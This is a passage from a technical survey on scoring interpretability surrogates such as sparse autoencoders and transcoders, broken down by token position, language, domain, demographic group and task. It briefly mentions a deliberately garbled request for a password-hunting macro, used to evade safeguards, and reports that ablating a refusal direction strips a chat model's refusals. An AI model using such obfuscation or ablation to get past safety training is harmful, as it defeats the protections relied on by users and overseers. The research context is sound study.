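Other template tokens are important despite being few. The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last token of the template, after it has read the whole request. For someone studying why a model refuses a request, that token may be the most important in the conversation, so it needs its own line in the results.

### Class tokens and patches in vision transformers

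A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Many also have a class token, which gathers information about the whole image rather than representing one patch. Some have a few extra blank tokens called registers, which the network can use as working space. For these models, breaking fidelity down by token role is more natural than breaking it down by position in the sequence.

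Image models have massive activations too. Certain patches, often in plain background areas, have very long activations, and the network seems to use them to store information about the whole image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) separates three groups in the image model DINOv2: registers, the 2.37% of patches with the longest activations, and ordinary patches. It trains separate SAEs for the first two groups.

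Delisle and Tan show that a low total FVU can hide a much higher FVU on content. On DINOv2's patch tokens, SAEs had a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343, about 26 times larger. The dominant direction accounted for 96.2% of the patch variance. In versions of the model with registers, its share was about 4%, and the two FVUs were nearly equal.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) found that whether a surrogate can replace the network depends partly on the role of the token. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Averaged over tokens and layers, the CLTs typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. When they put the CLTs into the running network, classification accuracy held up best if they replaced only the later layers, or replaced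 every layer but only for the class token.

The smaller-grid version of CLIP they used splits an image into 49 patches and adds one class token, so the class token gets 2% of the weight in a token average. But CLIP classifies images using only the class token, so an average over all tokens mostly measures fidelity on the patches.

The surrogate's explanation of the network also differs by token type. For patch tokens, each layer's CLT features mostly explained that layer's own MLP output. For the class token, the contributions were spread across many earlier layers. A claim about which layers matter in CLIP should therefore specify the token type and rely on the fidelity score for that type.

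### Scoring a surrogate by position

The first step is to score the first token by itself, and then group the remaining positions into bins that grow with depth. Bins of equal width would put most of the early rise into a single bin. With 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, bins that grow by a factor of four look like this:

| Positions | Tokens | Share of the corpus average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 0.1% |
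| 2–4 | 6,144 | 0.3% |
| 5–16 | 24,576 | 1.2% |
| 17–64 | 98,304 | 4.7% |
| 65–256 | 393,216 | 18.8% |
| 257–1,024 | 1,572,864 | 75.0% |

Three quarters of the corpus average comes from positions after 256. Many interpretability studies use prompts of a few dozen tokens, so the first four rows matter most for them, but those rows supply only about 6% of the average. If error rises with position, as it did in Gemma 2, the average overstates the error for these studies and probably understates it for studies of long conversations.

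It also helps to report the average number of active features in each bin, since flat error means something different if the SAE uses twice as many features in some bins to achieve it. The SAE's training context length should appear next to the table, because some features depend on position. Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active features in their GPT-2 SAEs were always position features, one growing stronger along the context and the other weaker. Those SAEs were trained on 64-token contexts, so the features were never trained at positions such as token 500.

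If a report masks the start token, template markers or tokens with massive activations, it should give the rule for choosing them, the share of tokens removed, and whether the surrogate still replaced the activations at those tokens during the run. To compute scores with and without the massive activations, the saved table needs only one more column, for the norm of the original activation at each layer.

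A surrogate may score badly at late positions for reasons other than position. If the evaluator uses whole documents, only long documents reach position 10,000, and these may be mostly books and code. Early positions contain more titles and opening lines. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), a paper about a new attention design, avoids this second problem by using data in which each sequence has been rotated by a random amount. Every position then has the same mixture of text on average, so if the model's loss is lower at token 100 than at token 90, the extra ten tokens of context must have helped. The same data would stop openings from distorting a fidelity curve, but it would not separate the effects of position number and context length, because late tokens have both a higher position number and more context.

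To separate these, a researcher can place the same passage at different depths. Suppose the passage is 64 tokens long and comes from the middle of a document. The researcher scores it in three settings:

1. at the start of the context, with nothing but the start token before it;
2. after 1,000 tokens of unrelated text;
3. after the 1,000 tokens that really came before it.

The surrogate should replace the model only on the passage's tokens, or errors from the preceding text will affect the score. Scoring should also skip the first few tokens of the passage, where the switch from unrelated text is abrupt.

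If the KL on the passage is 0.05 at the start, 0.06 after unrelated text and 0.11 after its real context, position alone adds very little, and most of the gap comes from the related information that the network has gathered. A surrogate that handles accumulated context better might close that gap. If the KL is also 0.11 after unrelated text, the content of the earlier text is not the cause, and the length of the training contexts is a more likely one. One way to make the unrelated text is to join sentences from different documents, as Luo and colleagues do, which keeps each sentence fluent but removes any connection between them. The original network may also predict the passage more easily in its real context, so that network's entropy should appear beside each KL.

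Image models allow a version of the same control. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two overlapping crops from one image, shifted by a single patch. The shared patches contain identical pixels, but their grid positions differ, as do the patches along the edge. In one CLIP model, they measured how far the class token's attention over the shared patches would have to move to turn one crop's pattern into the other's. The average distance was 2.5 for ordinary patches and 5.4 for patches with very long activations. The long activations moved to different places after the shift. A slice for such tokens should therefore select them by activation length in each run, since a list of positions from one image would miss them in the next.

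## Breaking fidelity down by input type and subgroup

Most surrogates fit best on text that resembles their training data. Published breakdowns show large losses on foreign languages and specialised subjects, and mostly smaller ones on conversations. The saved table already includes token position but not input type, so the researcher has to label each document with its source, language and format, or put together separate test sets.

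### Why surrogates miss rare kinds of text

An SAE or transcoder has a fixed number of features, and training puts them wherever they reduce the average error most. A feature only helps on tokens where it is active, so its worth to the training objective is roughly

worth of a feature = share of training tokens where it is active × squared error it removes at each one.

Suppose Russian makes up 0.1% of the training text, and a feature for some Russian construction would be active on 1% of Russian tokens, or one training token in 100,000. If the feature removes 10 units of squared error each time it is active, it reduces the average error per token by 0.0001. A feature that splits an English concept slightly more finely might remove only 1 unit, but if it is active on one token in 1,000, it reduces the average error by 0.001, ten times as much. The SAE learns the English feature, and the Russian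 construction ends up in the reconstruction error. A larger dictionary helps, but the SAE still learns the rare features last.

Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example, a request for an Office macro that hunts for passwords, written with scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refused. In the attribution graph, a diagram of how the features on one prompt influence each other and the output, features related to refusal were active where the model's reply begins. But almost every node on the garbled tokens was an error node. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. They don't find this surprising for a prompt so unlike ordinary text, but it makes safety research harder because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange text on purpose.

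*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a similar tendency for prompts unlike the network's training text. These prompts took more SAE features to describe than familiar ones and often had a larger reconstruction error. The SAEs in that paper can use as many features as they need, so the error would probably rise more in an SAE that always uses a fixed number.

### Specialised subjects and other languages

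Text can also be familiar to the network but not to the surrogate. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the layer 24 residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. They used text from FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the SAE had about 50 active features per token. They then scored it on United Nations debates, chemistry text and Russian web pages.

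They also tried a remedy. They left the general SAE unchanged and trained a small add-on SAE to predict its errors on one domain, using a billion tokens from that domain. The add-on reads the same activation x, and its output goes on top of the general SAE's:

x̂ = general SAE's reconstruction + add-on's prediction of the error.

Each add-on has only 1,024 features, about five of them active per token. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole general SAE on each domain. They report explained variance, which is 1 minus FVU, so the results in FVU are:

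| Test text | General SAE | With add-on SAE | Fine-tuned on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.281 | 0.281–0.283 | 0.483–0.552 |
| UN debates | 0.307 | 0.226 | 0.150 |
| Chemistry | 0.429 | 0.284 | 0.163 |
| Russian | 0.545 | 0.275 | 0.171 |

The general SAE leaves more than half of the variance unexplained on Russian, almost twice as much as on the web pages. The add-on halves the error on Russian. Fine-tuning lowers it further but nearly doubles the error on the web pages, as we would expect if a dictionary of limited size must lose some features to gain others.

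The chemistry add-on learned features that the general SAE lacked. One responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the general SAE's three most similar features responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the test in six more languages. The general SAE's FVU was 0.432 on Dutch, 0.441 on German, 0.457 on Italian, 0.468 on Portuguese, 0.490 on Polish and 0.652 on Japanese. The fit was worst on Russian and Japanese, the two languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. With add-ons, FVU was between 0.25 and 0.31 on all seven languages.

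The damage to predictions is harder to determine, though we can work out a minimum. The paper describes its loss figures as the change in loss, but the 2.385 on ordinary web pages looks like the whole loss with the SAE in place, and the paper doesn't list the original network's loss beside it. On Russian, the loss was 4.716 with the general SAE and 2.060 with the add-on. The original network presumably does no worse than 2.060, so the general SAE raised the loss by at least 2.66, which cuts the typical probability of the right token to about a fourteenth. The same subtraction on chemistry gives only 0.17. The FVUs on Russian and chemistry are not that far apart, so FVU alone would badly understate the difference in damage to predictions.

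A public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B was almost as faithful on Russian (FVU 0.343) as on web pages (0.328), but less faithful on chemistry (0.449). It isn't clear why its drop on Russian was so much smaller than the Qwen SAE's, because the network and probably the training text differ. A weakness in one surrogate may not carry over to another.

Lieberum and colleagues measured the fidelity of the Gemma Scope SAEs separately on subsets of The Pile, a different corpus from the one the SAEs were trained on. Judged by loss increase, the SAEs did best on a set of mathematics questions from DeepMind and worst on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. They suggest this is because the mathematics text is unusually formulaic and the SAEs' training text was mostly English. They plot these results without giving figures, so I wouldn't put a number on the gap. The good score on mathematics is probably weak evidence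 of how well the SAEs capture calculation, since formulaic wording is easy to predict.

### Balancing the training data

If training data causes the gap, one response is to balance the data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small language models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They trained CLTs on activations drawn equally from the five languages, regardless of the model's own training mix, so that the features would not favour the dominant language.

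The CLTs had replacement scores of 0.75 to 0.8, which is roughly the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features without passing through error nodes. The paper reports explained variance by layer, but it doesn't report either score by language. So the balancing is a sensible precaution, but we don't know how well it worked. The paper attributes the models' weaker performance outside English partly to faint features in the late layers, but a CLT that fitted Arabic worse than English might show faint Arabic features even if the network's own representations were strong.

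A few features in their CLTs were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in a single language, which may help explain the Russian result. An SAE trained almost entirely on English would gain little from learning a "this is Russian" feature, but without one its error would be higher at nearly every Russian token. That would explain how an add-on with five active features could halve the error, though nobody has tested this directly.

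Per-token averages are also hard to compare across languages. Even with a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language, Arabic words often split into small fragments, and much of the early layers' computation went into combining those fragments into words. A per-token average therefore covers different computation in Arabic than in English. If translations of the same passages are available, it's worth reporting the total KL per passage as well as the KL per token.

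### Chat models and conversations

Developers usually train a base model on ordinary text and then fine-tune it into a chat model that follows instructions. Because training SAEs is expensive, most public ones are trained on base models, and researchers often apply them to the chat versions. This changes both the type of text, which is now conversation, and the network's weights.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active per token, on base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. There were six models, with three layers in each, and 2 billion tokens of ordinary text per SAE. They then measured FVU in three settings:

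1. the base model reading ordinary text;
2. the base model reading conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot exchanges;
3. the chat model reading the same conversations.

Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models' conversations outperformed the base SAEs by about 9%. Each was trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, so a fully trained chat SAE may outperform them by more. The Qwen models showed almost no loss in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

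It isn't clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. An FVU of 0.20 would rise to about 0.28 if the 7–8% total is in percentage points, but only to about 0.215 if it is relative, an increase most researchers would ignore.

Base-model SAEs appear to transfer better to a chat model when measured by loss than by FVU. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, then compared base-model SAEs with SAEs trained on the chat model's activations. The base SAEs raised the loss on these replies only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but the difference in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. Errors on those new features would increase FVU but barely change the loss. However, they trained their chat SAEs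 on documents wrapped in a chat template, so the comparison doesn't show how much an SAE trained on real conversations would gain.

Substituting a base-model SAE into a chat model sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages. Fine-tuning trains a chat model to give good replies, not to predict what users will type, so a distorted version of the model may predict users' messages better by accident. Loss increase is therefore a poor measure of fidelity on those messages, and KL divergence is safer.

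The average error on conversations can also be low even when the fit is poor on the one thing a researcher wants to study. Galichin and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" in a small chat model, Gemma 2 2B, by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones at the last token before the reply. They then fitted the best combination of the 64 base-SAE features that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model. That combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, leaving 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained.

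Removing the rough reconstruction of the direction from the chat model's activations still cut the share of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe from 1.0 to about 0.1, as low as removing the true direction did. The features had captured the part of the direction that drives refusal and missed a large part that apparently matters less. An intervention like this is better evidence than the reconstruction score for a claim about what controls a behaviour.

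### Grids of training text against test text

Standard evaluations often can't show these gaps, because the test text comes from the same source as the training text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets aside a billion tokens for evaluation, but all of them come from FineWeb-Edu, the collection the SAEs were trained on. The Qwen SAE with the FVU of 0.545 on Russian was trained on the same collection, and a test of this kind would have missed its poor fit on Russian.

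*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tests its SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on both held-out samples of their training mix and outside text. The mix was 64% text from The Pile, 35% chatbot conversations and 1% examples related to misaligned behaviour. On 200 held-out samples, the SAEs explained 77.6% of the variance and recovered 98.3% of the loss. The outside test uses 500 documents from WikiText-103, which is text from English Wikipedia. The Pile also contains Wikipedia, so this test is closer to the training data than it seems. Because the paper studies how safety and language interact, reporting fidelity separately for each language would be more informative.

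A more systematic approach is to score several surrogates on several kinds of text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on three datasets: The Pile, the web collection FineWeb, and text that the language model itself generated from only a start token. They tested every SAE on all three, plus OpenWebText and TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. They measured loss change, squared error and explained variance for GPT-2 small, a Gemma model and three Llama models.

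In a table with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset, the scores in a column are all measured on the same text, so they differ because of the training data. Scores along a row also vary with how hard each text is to reconstruct, so a bad score relative to the rest of the row doesn't show that the training data is at fault.

The SAEs trained on FineWeb were less faithful than those trained on the model's own output, with significantly larger loss changes across the test sets. The SAEs trained on The Pile did about as well as the self-trained ones, perhaps because The Pile is varied. The choice of web collection therefore mattered more than whether the text came from the web. The SAEs were small, with about 12,000 to 18,000 features and 100 to 150 million training tokens. The test sets are mostly English prose, so these results can't show what would happen on Japanese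 or chemistry, where I expect the differences to be much larger.

### Unfamiliar structure in small networks

Researchers found this kind of gap before SAEs became the standard tool. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the few dimensions that mattered most on 1,000 training strings.

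With four dimensions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Anyone studying only the simplified network would have concluded that the original generalises worse than it does.

Another simplification, from Friedman and colleagues, replaced each attention pattern with one that puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token, which requires no training data. The simplified model matched the original on every test set except strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. A surrogate can therefore be unfaithful on unfamiliar inputs because it is more accurate than the original, and a test that only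 looks for lost accuracy would miss this.

They also split the strings with unfamiliar patterns into those of up to 32 tokens and those that were longer. The strings with familiar patterns were much shorter than the training strings, none of them longer than 30 tokens, so comparing them with all the unfamiliar strings would have mixed up the effects of novelty and length.

The gaps also appeared on more natural text, in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The simplified models were again less faithful on unfamiliar code, namely more deeply nested Java and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

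### Groups of people

A surrogate can also fit some groups of people better than others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, using simple surrogates, such as linear models, that approximate a complicated classifier's decisions either around one person's record or over the whole dataset. The four datasets covered income, passing the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending, with groups defined by sex or race.

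They define two measures of unevenness:

maximum gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group;

mean gap among groups = average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups, ignoring sign.

Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% lower than the average. Rebalancing the groups when training the surrogate, or giving more weight to the groups it fit poorly, reduced the gaps but did not remove them, and the benefit depended on the dataset and method.

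They also prove that uneven errors distort what a surrogate shows about fairness. Write the surrogate's output for a person as the classifier's output plus an error, and average over each group. The difference between the groups' averages is then

surrogate's group difference = classifier's group difference + (mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 0).

Suppose a classifier approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. If the surrogate's approval rate is 5 points too low for the first group and 5 points too high for the second, it shows 55% for both, and the classifier looks fair. If the groups are the same size, these errors average to zero over the whole dataset, so the overall mean error does not reveal the problem. Because the direction of each error affects the measured gap between groups, a researcher using a surrogate to judge fairness needs the signed error for each group as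 well as the overall fidelity.

Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations such as sex and race because the samples would have been too small. For language models, the corresponding slices could be dialects, or prompts that are identical except for a person's name. Matched prompts are convenient because any difference in KL comes from the name. Evaluations of SAEs have concentrated on subject, language and register, and I'd like to see matched prompts tried.

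### Choosing slices and judging the gaps

The surrogate's intended use should determine the slices. For a study of why a chat model refuses requests, useful slices would include harmful requests in the chat template, harmless requests of similar length, the same requests in each language the study covers, and garbled versions of them. At least one slice should come from outside the surrogate's training data. This requires checking what the training data contains, since a dataset with a different name may contain the same text.

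When fidelity is low on a slice, the researcher needs to know whether the training data is responsible or the text is hard to reconstruct. Training a second surrogate on the slice can show which. It should have the same number of features as the first, about the same number of active features, and enough training tokens for a fair comparison.

In the Qwen results, the general SAE's FVU on UN debates was only 0.026 worse than on web pages, but 0.157 worse than that of an SAE fine-tuned on the debates. The general SAE was therefore missing a good deal that an SAE of its size could capture, which the comparison with web pages alone would not have shown. On Russian, its FVU was 0.264 worse than on web pages and 0.374 worse than that of an SAE fine-tuned on Russian. The fine-tuned SAE did better on Russian than the general one did on web pages, so Russian activations are not especially hard to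 reconstruct, and the training data accounts for the whole gap.

If a surrogate trained on the slice does no better than the general one, more text of that kind is unlikely to help, and a larger dictionary, more active features or a different kind of surrogate is more likely to work. If the slice-trained surrogate does much better, an add-on SAE may be the easiest repair, provided it has enough training data. Koriagin and colleagues found that add-ons trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could cut explained variance on general text by up to 31%, so the researcher should rescore ordinary text after any repair, along with the slice that prompted it.

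## Breaking fidelity down by task and capability

A surrogate can fit a kind of text well and still impair something the network does with that text. In published results, swapping in a single SAE lowers scores on standard benchmarks by about one to six points, and the surrogate with the better average sometimes does worse on a particular task.

### Two reconstructions with the same error

Squared error measures the size of a mistake but not its direction, which may matter for a task. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and sparsity while each preserves a quantity that the other distorts.

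The quantity in the proof is a linear readout, a weighted sum of an activation's entries that predicts some label, such as whether the current word is a name. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

average squared prediction error + λ × sum of squared weights,

where the penalty λ keeps the weights small and pulls the predictions towards zero. Deshpande fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstruction, using the same labels, and measures how far apart their predictions are.

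The two-dimensional case needs only two tokens. Set λ to 0.5 and compare two SAEs:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Active features per token | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | | |
| SAE A | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| SAE B | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 1 | 0.25 |

If a label is 1 at token 1 and 0 at token 2, only the first entry of the activation helps to predict it. When that entry is t at token 1, the ridge prediction there is t² ÷ (t² + 1). The original activation and SAE B both give 0.5. SAE A gives 2.25 ÷ 3.25 = 0.69, which differs from the original by 0.19, a squared distortion of 0.037. With the opposite label, SAE A matches the original and SAE B is off by 0.19. The two SAEs tie on squared error, on sparsity and on distortion averaged over the two labels, so none of those scores would help someone choose between them for a single label.

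The distortion here is mild, and SAE A's prediction has even moved closer to the true label. In a harsher version, SAE A outputs zero at token 1 and SAE B outputs zero at token 2. Both have a squared error of 1 and use half a feature per token on average, but the first label can't be read from SAE A's output and is intact in SAE B's.

Deshpande's proof concerns readouts that a researcher refits after the reconstruction, whereas the network's later layers stay fixed. The same example also works for a fixed readout. A later neuron that reads the first entry at token 1 should receive 1, which it does with SAE B, but with SAE A it receives 1.5.

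### A better average and a worse task

Deshpande also trained three SAEs with an extra term in the objective that rewards preserving readouts. Each had 16,384 features, about 32 of them active per token, and reconstructed the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small. Deshpande compared each with an ordinary SAE trained from the same starting weights on the same tokens. In every pair, the new SAE had slightly lower squared error, and its KL divergence on 2,048 sequences of web text was 1.0% to 2.6% lower.

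The ranking reversed on indirect object identification (IOI), a closely studied task in interpretability research. The prompt mentions two people and then repeats one of them, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the network should finish with the other name. GPT-2 small was right on 99.66% of 2,048 such prompts. Its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in all three pairs.

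This result comes from one layer of a small network, and the gap is only two points. But choosing between the SAEs by squared error or KL would have meant picking the worse one for studying IOI every time. This is probably because an average can improve while some directions get worse. The new SAEs preserved 67% to 69% of random readouts clearly better and 9% to 10% clearly worse. IOI may depend on some of the readouts that got worse, although Deshpande did not test this.

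### Testing one task closely

Accuracy misses a partial loss in performance unless the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) therefore scores IOI by the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages about 3.3, a difference at which the right name is about 27 times as likely as the wrong one.

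They put two questions to each reconstruction. The sufficiency score tests whether the reconstruction is enough to do the task:

sufficiency = logit difference with the reconstruction in place ÷ original logit difference.

The necessity score tests whether the task needs the reconstruction. For this, they replace the activation with its average over IOI prompts plus the SAE's error. This removes everything specific to the prompt that the SAE captured and keeps everything it missed:

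necessity = 1 − |difference with mean plus error − difference with mean alone| ÷ |original difference − difference with mean alone|.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mean alone gives a logit difference of 0.3. If adding the error raises it to 0.6, necessity is 1 − (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 3.0 = 0.9, so the SAE captured nearly all the information the task uses. If adding the error raises it to 2.7, necessity is only 0.2, because the part the SAE missed can do most of the task by itself. An SAE can be sufficient without being necessary when the network holds the same information in two places and the SAE captures only one.

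A poor score might mean that the SAE is bad, or that no small set of features could describe the task. To tell these apart, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary by hand from three facts about each prompt: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for each fact is the average activation over prompts where that fact holds, minus the average over all prompts. Three such vectors per prompt reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, so a sparse description was possible.

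Makelov and colleagues then tested simple early SAEs. The ones trained on IOI prompts did well on both scores, unlike those trained on general web text. They attribute the difference to training data, which fits the pattern for specialised subjects and foreign languages. Newer designs might narrow the gap. In a test of editing one fact about a prompt by swapping features, two later designs trained on IOI prompts came close to the hand-built dictionary, while the simple design did markedly worse.

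The method takes a lot of work because someone has to know which facts matter to the task before building the dictionary, so it suits a study of one behaviour better than a survey of many.

### Benchmark scores with an SAE in place

Standard benchmarks test a broader range of abilities and take less effort to run. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three sizes of Gemma 2 with and without an SAE inserted. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Both offer four options, so guessing scores 25%. The last column below shows how much of the original model's margin over guessing remains with the SAE inserted.

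| Network | Benchmark | Original | With SAE | Points lost | Margin over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 5.1 | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 4.1 | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 5.8 | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 2.9 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 1.2 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 4.3 | 89% |

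The two smaller networks lose more on MMLU than on HellaSwag, while the largest loses less. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the reversal at 27B is probably real, and the loss on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict the loss on another. Raw and rescaled losses can also rank the networks differently. The 9B network loses more points on MMLU than the 2B network but keeps a larger share of its margin, because its original margin was larger.

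Results on a third benchmark, TruthfulQA, were too noisy to rank. Its multiple-choice score fell by 1.0, 3.4 and 3.6 points in the three networks, and each score had a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Chen and colleagues then trained a small set of extra weights in the network on 15 million tokens from The Pile to reduce the KL that the SAE caused. Across their tests on held-out text, this closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss. It recovered a similar or somewhat smaller share of the lost benchmark points, 26% to 33% on MMLU and 29% to 45% on HellaSwag. The loss still got worse on 37% of tokens. The extra weights also change the network under study, which may be unacceptable when the conclusion has to apply to the original.

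These scores all come from a single SAE. When Chen and colleagues put five SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once, the loss rose to almost 10. A model that predicts words from their overall frequency has a lower loss than that, so a benchmark score would be meaningless.

### Tasks with long answers

A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) tests surrogates on both next-token prediction and complete answers. The paper studies a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned to reason at length. Its surrogate keeps the MLPs from before fine-tuning and adds a small transcoder at each of the 28 layers to reproduce what fine-tuning changed.

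The surrogate's most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned network's on 9.2% to 13.6% of 5 million tokens, depending on how many features it used. For comparison, Hu and colleagues ran a hybrid with the old MLPs and no transcoders, which differed on 28.5%. On four reasoning benchmarks, the surrogates typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added.

Top-1 agreement can be a poor measure of whether a surrogate has a skill. The hybrid agreed with the fine-tuned network on 71.5% of tokens, but scored 5.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 21.2% on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions where guessing would score 25%. Most tokens in a long solution are easy to predict, so agreement on them is almost no evidence that the surrogate can solve the problem.

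Next-token scores also miss errors that build up when the surrogate writes its own text. AIME answers ran to about 13,000 tokens, so a 9.2% disagreement rate means the most likely token differs in about 1,200 places. Most of these differences are probably harmless choices between similar words. But the surrogate has to continue from what it wrote, and it sometimes fell into repeating itself. The version with the fewest active features did this in 26.7% of AIME answers and 3.6% of the shorter MATH-500 answers, compared with 0.0% and 0.2% for the fine-tuned network.

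Accuracy varied less than these rates, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the loops mostly occur on questions the surrogate would have got wrong anyway. They also fine-tuned the old MLPs directly, without sparsity, to check how much the transcoders themselves reduced fidelity. That version still differed from the target on 8.5% of tokens and fell short on the benchmarks by a comparable amount. Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from their training data, which was smaller than the original fine-tuning set and came from a different model.

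### A fidelity table for agent memory

Mao and colleagues took their prompts from the three stages of an AI agent's memory system. In the Write stage, the network extracts a fact from a conversation. In Manage, it decides whether to add, update, delete or ignore a fact, and in Read it answers a question from the stored facts. For each size of Qwen-3, they ran 50 prompts per stage and compared the replacement model with the original at the token where the answer begins:

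| Network | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

With 150 prompts per network, the gap between 98.7% and 97.3% agreement is the difference between two disagreements and four. KL can differ between networks with the same agreement rate. It is three times as high at 14B as at 0.6B, although the surrogate picks a different token on the same number of prompts at both sizes.

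The table averages over the three stages, but the paper's main claim is about a difference between them. In the 0.6B network, removing the ten main features for Manage changed the answer, while removing those for Write or Read had no detectable effect. Mao and colleagues cite the 98.7% agreement as evidence that poor transcoders did not cause this difference. The averages are close enough to perfect to limit how poor any one stage can be. With only two disagreements in 150, every stage has at least 48 matches out of 50, and since KL cannot be negative, no stage can have a mean KL above 0.0012.

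A more serious doubt is whether the fidelity test included the error terms from the local replacement models that Mao and colleagues use to trace circuits. If it did, near-perfect agreement follows from the construction, and the few mismatches could be rounding errors. The test would then provide no evidence about the transcoders. Scoring the replacement model again without the error terms, and listing the three stages separately, would settle both points.

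### Induction and multiple choice

A local replacement model matches the original exactly on its prompt, so its fidelity score is perfect on every task, even though its explanation leaves out the main step for some tasks. Each attention head computes which earlier tokens to attend to and copies information from them. Ameisen and colleagues freeze these attention patterns at their values in the original network, so their attribution graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why.

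Induction is the simplest case. Given "Ms Okafor took the early train. That evening, Ms", a network can predict "Okafor" with a head that attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. With attention frozen, the graph shows "Okafor" flowing from the first sentence to the output, but it omits the match between the two copies of "Ms", which is how the network located the name.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Suppose the network answers "B" because a head at the answer position attends to option B and copies its letter. The graph then shows the letter B arriving at the output. The comparison that singled out option B is part of computing the head's attention pattern, so the graph can omit the reasoning the researcher wanted to see.

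The IOI task also depends on this kind of choice. In the circuit that Makelov and colleagues describe, early heads detect the repeated name, and later heads use that signal to avoid attending to that name, so they copy the other one. Ameisen and colleagues found a hint of the problem in their example of a network completing the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns.

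A full replacement model, by contrast, computes attention afresh, so transcoder errors can lower its score on multiple-choice questions by changing where the heads attend. To measure this effect, a researcher can run the model again with attention patterns copied from the original network. If accuracy is 40% with fresh attention and 85% with the copied patterns, most of the loss comes from heads attending to the wrong place. Even if both figures were 95%, the graph would not explain how the heads choose where to attend, because the surrogate replaces only the MLPs.

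### Arithmetic

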